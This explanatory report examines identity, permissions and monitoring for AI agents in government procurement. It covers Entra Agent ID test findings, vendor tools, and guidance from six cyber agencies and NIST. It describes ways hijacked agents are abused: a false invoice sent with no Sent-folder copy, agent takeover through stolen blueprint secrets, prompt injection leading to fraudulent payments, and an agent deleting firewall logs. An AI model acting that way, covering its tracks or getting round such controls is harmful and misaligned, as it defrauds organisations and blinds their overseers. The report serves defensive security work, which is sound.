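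According to Graeber, an agent's rights are the intersection of its own permissions and the user's roles. In an example from his logs, the account held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra, but the agent's token covered only mail, mailbox settings, groups and basic profile information. This limit greatly reduced what the agent could do, although it could still send a false invoice from a trusted address.

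The records also show the limits of checking only at sign-in. The account required multifactor authentication, but Entra accepted an earlier check recorded in the user's token, so the agent did not have to ask him again. The email left 20 seconds after the agent signed in. According to the sign-in log, the token did not support continuous access evaluation, so an administrator who noticed the email might have had to wait for the token to expire. This was one test with one client program, and other programs may receive tokens that support it.

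The request also kept the mail system from saving a copy in the Sent folder, so a user who looked there for evidence of a hijacked agent would have found none.

### What outside testers found

Compass Security spent about two weeks examining Agent ID, and its published demonstrations date from late May 2026. It first looked at how much power an agent identity can hold. Entra blocks agents from some privileged roles, including Global Administrator, but allows others, such as the role for managing the organisation's mail system.

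The testers also tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91%. Compass classifies six of the allowed Microsoft Graph permissions as dangerous. In one case, Entra blocked a permission to change application records but allowed a similar one that also let its holder add credentials to applications. Someone with authority has to grant these permissions to an agent, but the result shows that an organisation can't rely on Entra to prevent excessive rights.

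An administrator may also overlook permissions that an agent inherits through its blueprint, because these do not appear in a list of the agent identity's own permissions. To see everything the procurement agent can do, the agency has to check the blueprint as well.

In roughly 460 further tests, Compass examined who could change blueprints and agent identities, and only 60 attempts succeeded. Sponsors could add other sponsors but had no other technical control, and two existing roles for managing applications gave no control over agents. However, a blueprint's owners could change its credentials, and so could holders of two administrator roles for AI.

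Compass used these findings to demonstrate two ways to take over an agent. In one, an attacker who already controlled a blueprint owner's account added a new secret to the blueprint, signed in as one of its agents and used that agent's excessive rights to make the owner a Global Administrator. The agent's token lasted about ten minutes, but this short lifetime gave little protection because the attacker could use the new secret, which was valid for a year, to get more tokens.

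The other attack began when an administrator approved an outside organisation's blueprint. The attacker controlled the blueprint's credentials and could create agents in the victim's directory. Those agents inherited the permissions the administrator had approved. Genuine suppliers of agents can use the same arrangement, so if someone stole a supplier's blueprint credentials, every customer that had approved the blueprint might be exposed, much as Drift's customers were.

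Both attacks must start with either a compromised owner or an administrator who approves a malicious request. Compass recommends protecting blueprint owners and the two AI administrator roles as highly privileged accounts, and giving agents delegated permissions where possible instead of rights they can use without a user. It did not test Conditional Access, and it warns that the product is changing quickly.

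A separate flaw in the preview version let someone with only the role for managing agents take over directory entries for programs unrelated to agents, according to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*. SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* reports that Microsoft released a fix on 9 April 2026, two weeks before Silverfort published its findings. Silverfort sells identity security products, but Microsoft's fix supports its account.

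### Microsoft's October announcement

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced functions that would bring Entra closer to context-aware monitoring. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes three of them:

- Dynamic Permissions would give an agent only the rights an approved task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never rights its user lacks.
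- Dynamic Agent Risk would combine signals from identity systems, data, devices, networks and the agent's own activity into a rating that changes while the agent works.
- Dynamic Conditional Access would use that rating to restrict the agent by degrees, for example by blocking changes but still allowing it to read.

Microsoft's example is an agent that processes expenses. If the agent came across suspect text and then tried something outside its job, it could lose the right to approve expenses but still review them. If the risk rose further, the system could isolate or stop the agent. Microsoft claims this can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

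For the procurement agent, this could fill the gap in the current access policies. A high risk rating could stop the agent from changing supplier records even when it acts for the officer, without interrupting her own work. But the announcement, as Help Net Security reports it, includes no release date, false-alarm rate, test results or explanation of how the system would work out which rights a task needs.

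Microsoft also plans for its security tools to discover 35 more types of agent that run on employees' own computers, for a total of 60, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. An administrator could then give a discovered agent its own identity and apply policies to it. This would make local agents easier to list, but would not by itself keep them out of the officer's signed-in browser sessions.

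### Other vendors and open software

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Okta also offer identity services for agents. Okta presented its product in autumn 2025. Techzine found it very similar to Microsoft's because both list agents as manageable accounts in the same interface as people. Okta also promotes Cross App Access, which builds on the Identity Assertion grant for connecting applications. Google Cloud bases its agent identities on SPIFFE. Amazon's AgentCore includes a gateway that can check tool calls against written rules, which Entra's access policies do not do.

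Microsoft Entra can provide identities for agents built on Amazon's Bedrock platform, on Google Cloud or in n8n, a tool for automating workflows. But its Conditional Access policies protect only resources that use Entra for sign-in. If a Bedrock agent has an Entra identity but opens a database with an Amazon credential, Amazon's permissions determine what it may read.

The open-source SPIRE verifies which program is running, but doesn't record which user the agent serves or evaluate its tool calls. An agency could add Keycloak to issue tokens and put a gateway in front of its tools, but Keycloak's support for delegation is still in preview. The agency's own engineers would also have to connect and maintain these parts.

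The table compares Microsoft's products, including the Microsoft Agent Framework, with SPIRE. The framework's experimental version of FIDES adds provenance labels to an agent's data.

| System | Own identity | User and agent both recorded | Policy on each tool call | Data provenance | Mid-session revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID, acting for a user | Yes | Yes, but a full account needs several logs | No, checks at token issue or refresh | Not documented | At some systems, for certain events |
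| Entra Agent ID, acting as itself | Yes | Agent only | No, checks at token issue or refresh | Not documented | At some systems, for certain events |
| Entra Agent ID, with its own user account | Yes | Agent's account only | No, checks at token issue or refresh | Sensitivity labels in preview, which do not show who wrote the data | At some systems, for certain events |
| Microsoft's October 2026 functions | Yes, with new types for local agents | Announced | Announced | Checks for untrusted instructions announced, but no labels described | Announced |
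| Microsoft Agent Framework with FIDES | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, experimental | Yes, experimental | Not its purpose |
| SPIRE | Yes | Program only | No | No | No, relies on short-lived credentials |

No system in the table offers all five functions in a finished product. To get close with Microsoft's current products, the agency would have to combine Entra Agent ID with the Agent Framework, and its developers would have to label every tool. Even then, Entra and the Framework would make their decisions separately. Entra might issue a valid token for a tool call that the Framework refused because the data came from a stranger. The refusal is useful only if every call has to pass through the Framework.

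Buyers can also use the columns as questions for the other vendors. They should ask each question separately for every way the vendor's agents can sign in, because the answers for Entra differ depending on whether the agent acts for a user or for itself.

### Adoption, and evidence that the products work

Independent figures on how many organisations give their agents separate identities seem scarce. Help Net Security quotes Terrell Cox, a security executive at Microsoft, saying the company is "already operating in a world of hundreds of thousands of agents". In this statement, Cox was promoting a product, not reporting survey results, and didn't specify how many of those agents Microsoft runs itself or how many have fewer rights than the people they work for.

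Some organisations will adopt agent identities without separately deciding to. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft began automatically moving older agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for creating agents, to Entra Agent ID in September 2026. This will increase the number of agent identities, but an agent that keeps all its old permissions after the move is no better contained than before. A useful survey would therefore cover agents' permissions as well as their identities.

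No one seems to have published an independent test of whether a hijacked agent does less damage under Entra, or under the services from Amazon, Google and Okta, than it would with an employee's account. The outside examinations of Entra are useful but did not measure this. Graeber showed that an investigator can trace a delegated action to both the user and the agent. Compass Security and Silverfort found ways to take over agents and other programs through the identity system itself.

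Such a test would not be difficult to design. Testers could plant the same hostile instructions for two versions of an agent, one with the employee's full rights and one with its own identity and limited rights. They could then count the records each version read or changed and the legitimate tasks it completed.

An agency can run a small version of this test before buying. It can hide a harmless instruction in a test mailbox, such as one to change a dummy supplier's phone number, and check whether the register rejects the change. It can then disable the agent mid-task and measure how long each system keeps accepting its token.

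## What have governments asked for and put in place?

A government agency that buys an identity service for its AI agents still has to follow its government's rules on security and records, most of which predate such agents. Much of what governments have published specifically about agents is advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released in May 2026, covers both separate identities and monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies, and imposes no legal duties.

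### Only low-risk tasks

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process, which may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

The procurement agent would probably fail this test, because the three quotes contain prices that rival bidders must not see. An agency that followed the advice strictly could let the agent collect published list prices, but the officer would have to compare the confidential quotes herself. The six agencies leave it to each organisation to classify its agents' actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility.

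The guidance isn't entirely consistent on this limit. The introduction allows "only" low-risk tasks, but the conclusion recommends "beginning with" them, which suggests that organisations may move on to riskier tasks later. Other passages recommend human approval for resetting systems and deleting critical records, which are not low-risk tasks.

### The agencies' procurement scenario

One of the guidance's invented scenarios resembles the officer's case. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that the agent can approve purchases and write to vendors. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts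 and approve payments. Nobody receives an alert, and the log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

In the officer's case, the log was misleading because it named her instead of the agent. Here the log correctly names the agent, but the entries still look like normal work. The organisation gave the agent's separate identity too many rights and never reviewed them, so the identity doesn't limit the damage. If the agent had been able to draft payments but not approve them, the attacker could not have completed the fraud through this agent alone.

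### Identity, credentials and monitoring

The table applies some of the agencies' main recommendations to the procurement agent.

| Area | Recommendation | Effect on the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A distinct identity for each agent, with its own keys or certificates, in a registry of trusted agents | Systems reject any agent or key that is not in the registry |
| Credential lifetime | Temporary credentials that expire when the job ends, in place of long-lived secrets | The agent loses access once it has drafted the order |
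| Checks at each call | A central service that verifies identity and rights for every request | The supplier register gets a new decision before it returns each record |
| Segmentation | Separate agents for separate functions, and separate domains for high-risk agents | A hijacked procurement agent cannot reach the payment agent's systems |
| Monitoring | Records of prompts, tool calls, memory use and decisions, with alerts or pauses for unusual patterns | Opening the contract archive during a price comparison can pause the task |

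ASD's ACSC and its partners advise giving each agent its own keys or certificates. Microsoft's Entra agent identity doesn't quite fit this advice because it has no keys or certificates of its own and relies on its blueprint's credential. An agency that wanted to follow the advice closely would probably need a separate blueprint for every agent.

The six agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This would reveal agents that employees started without permission and entries for agents that no longer exist.

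For connections between agents and other services, the agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates, for non-repudiation. Mutual TLS shows who is at each end of a connection, but it doesn't put a signature on each request that an investigator could check later. The agencies also recommend signing commands, which would provide better evidence.

The agencies set no maximum credential lifetime in minutes. Tying a credential to a job works well for a two-minute price comparison, but an agent that sorts incoming mail all year has a job with no obvious end. The agency running it would have to divide the work into short tasks and issue new credentials for each. The agencies recommend fresh cryptographic proof for every privileged call. They also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, but an agent hijacked by malicious text in a price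 quote would pass that check.

They use another scenario to explain why they recommend checking permissions at each call. An organisation checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up and stores the result. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component and uses the agent's stored permissions to reach functions for managing customer accounts. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

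Checking each request separately helps only if the policy considers more than the agent's standing permissions. If the central service only confirmed that the support agent may manage accounts, it would approve each of the attacker's calls. To block them, it would have to compare each call with the support ticket, as a context-aware monitor does. Entra's access policies do not apply to each call, so they do not meet the recommendation.

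Segmentation should also protect the logs. In a third scenario, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system, although the insider does not. The agencies recommend that agents run without write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

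ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring agents with several independent systems that compare an agent's own reports with system logs. The agencies acknowledge that detectors trained on normal behaviour may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. They also warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs that make important entries hard to find.

The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This safeguard seems weak against prompt injection, because agents that run on the same model and read the same quote could all follow instructions hidden in it.

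The guidance lists many measures but doesn't rank them by cost or benefit, and it cites no tests of how much each one reduces damage. An agency with a small security team will therefore have to decide for itself which to adopt first. The six agencies concede that methods for evaluating agents' security are still immature, and they advise organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until those methods improve.

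### What NIST has proposed

NIST is working on more detailed instructions, which will also be voluntary. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. It would cover five areas:

- **Identification:** enabling access systems to distinguish agents from people.
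- **Authorisation:** granting rights to agents and enforcing them.
- **Delegation:** linking an agent to the user it acts for.
- **Logging:** linking each action, and the data it produces, to the agent.
- **Data flows:** recording where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a policy can take this into account before the agent acts.

The last area would add provenance tracking to a project that is otherwise mainly about identity. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, the paper lists SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and NGAC, a standard for access rules that change in response to events.

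The project was to begin with agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues suggested three uses: helping staff with everyday tasks, analysing security data, and developing software. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal, and retrieval-augmented generation, which Microsoft 365 Copilot used when researchers found EchoLeak. The first version of the project would therefore not have covered two of the best-documented cases.

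The paper drew more than 600 responses, some of which informed the August post in which NIST criticised credential sharing and warned of approval fatigue. NIST compares this fatigue to attacks in which someone floods an employee's phone with sign-in prompts until she approves one. It also describes a risk in elicitation, a function of the Model Context Protocol that lets an agent ask its user for more information. The agent could ask the officer for her password and then impersonate her. The protocol's documentation warns developers against using elicitation for sensitive information.

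NIST points to "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of prompts. In a flight plan, which resembles a task policy, the user approves a set of actions in advance. But setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection in Yan's experiment, so flight plans also need testing with real users.

### Has anyone built it?

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These appear to be the final version of the document that its August post called a draft. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

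Under the principles summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions, and its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. For example, if the procurement agent decided to change a supplier's bank details, that decision could not give it permission to do so.

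NIST wants organisations to combine these measures. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused-deputy attack takes delegation, narrow rights, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

The principles cover consumer as well as business uses, so the project now seems broader than the concept paper proposed. An agent that a citizen uses to fill in a benefits form, for instance, would be harder to control than the procurement agent, because the government doesn't issue the agent's identity and may not be able to distinguish the agent from the citizen.

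There is no sign that NIST has built a demonstration yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November about NIST's next steps, calls the demonstration project "planned". A week later, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.) The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and accepts new ones continuously. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems, architectures and build details.

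Neither the six-agency guidance nor NIST's concept paper names a government body that already runs agents with separate identities or checks each of their actions. The scenarios in the guidance are invented, and Booth and colleagues were still asking agencies which uses they were considering. So neither document shows how well the controls work in a government office, how often they block legitimate work, or how quickly an agency can cut off an agent.

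### Control overlays and mandatory security rules

NIST is also planning security control overlays for AI agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

For example, the catalogue already requires least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the access they need. An overlay for agents could explain how to apply this to a program that chooses its own steps, perhaps by ending its access when the task ends.

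An overlay could have more influence on US agencies than a practice guide, which only shows one way to build a system. The federal standard FIPS 200 already requires civilian agencies to select controls from the catalogue, and assessors check whether the agencies have applied them. An agency could adopt an overlay as the basis for those assessments, but would not automatically have to.

### Australia's requirements for agencies

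The Australian Government has added an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard for AI in government. Unlike the six-agency guidance, it distinguishes between what agencies "must" and "should" do. The standard is not legislation, and the addendum's provisions for the whole life of an AI system mention no penalty for an agency that ignores them. Those provisions contain three requirements:

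- The agency must define what each agent is responsible for and make a person accountable for the agent's decisions.
- People must oversee the system, either by approving actions before they take effect or by watching and intervening when necessary.
- The agency must be able to explain how the system makes decisions.

Most of the measures listed under each requirement are optional. For example, an agency may keep records that let auditors trace accountability back to an agent's actions. A separate identity would make this much easier, but the provisions for the whole life of a system do not require one. An agency could apparently let an agent use an employee's account and still meet the requirement by naming her as the accountable person, even if nobody could distinguish the agent's actions from her own.

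The addendum suggests recording a model's written reasoning to help explain its decisions, as long as this does not expose personal or sensitive data. This record may be useful, but it is not reliable evidence, because a hijacked agent could write that it changed a supplier's bank details at the supplier's request. The tool call and the source of the request would show more clearly what happened.

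The provisions on memory are recommendations. Agencies should decide what an agent may store and for how long, protect its memory from leaks and planted text, and remove outdated information. They should also keep everything that record-keeping rules require, which may include prompts that agents wrote themselves. An agency therefore has to identify official records before it lets an agent clear its memory.

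### Smart cards and agents

Many US federal employees sign in with a Personal Identity Verification card, a smart card whose chip holds private keys. The employee inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the keys never leave the chip. This protects well against someone who steals a password, but an agent on the employee's computer can still use any open sessions without using the card.

Under FIPS 201, NIST's standard for the card, software can reuse the sign-in key without another PIN while the card remains unlocked, but every digital signature requires a deliberate action by the cardholder. If orders took effect only with the officer's digital signature, a hijacked agent could not complete one without her. But she could still sign an order without noticing the rival prices in its notes.

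Smart cards also make it harder to put a gateway in front of an older system. A gateway can store an employee's password and sign in for her, but it can't copy the key from her card. The agency has to change the older system to accept a delegated token or to trust the gateway to report who is asking.

### Need-to-know rules and combined records

Under the 2009 US executive order on classified information, a person may see such information only if an official has found her eligible, she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and she needs to know the information for her work. Two analysts with the same clearance can therefore have access to different files. If they share an agent, it has to check each analyst's need to know before it retrieves anything, and it must not carry information between them in its memory. Classified work falls outside the six agencies' advice to use agents only for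 non-sensitive tasks, but many unclassified files, such as those on tax and criminal investigations, have similar restrictions.

The same executive order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none reveals alone. For example, each record of a laptop delivery may be harmless, but a table of all deliveries could show where an agency is setting up a covert investigation team. A clerk would need days to assemble that table, but an agent might do it in a minute to answer an ordinary question about stock.

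Provenance labels do not solve this by themselves. Under the usual rule, anyone who may read every delivery record may also read the combined table. If an agent combines two records *x* and *y* into a sensitive result *z*, that rule can only set an upper limit:

readers(*z*) ⊆ readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Somebody still has to decide how much smaller the group should be. Limiting the number of records per request would help, but a patient user could ask for them in small batches. Among other questions, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined and whether the user may see the result.

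### Records laws and cloud authorisation

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, and they cannot destroy official records without an approved schedule. If the officer uses the agent's comparison to choose a supplier, the agency may have to keep the comparison, and perhaps her request and the quotes behind it. A log of only hashes would not be enough, because nobody could tell from it why the agency chose that supplier. The agency therefore has to keep the full text, encrypted and with restricted access.

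Cloud services need security approval before a US federal agency can use them. The FedRAMP programme assesses these services against a common set of controls, and an official at each agency then authorises the service for that agency's systems. The approval covers particular services and features, so if a supplier adds an agent to a product the agency already uses, the agency has to check whether the approval covers the agent. An outside tool server that the agent connects to may need its own approval.

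FedRAMP approval doesn't show that a particular agent has suitable permissions. The agency could run the procurement agent on an authorised service and still let it change every supplier's bank details.
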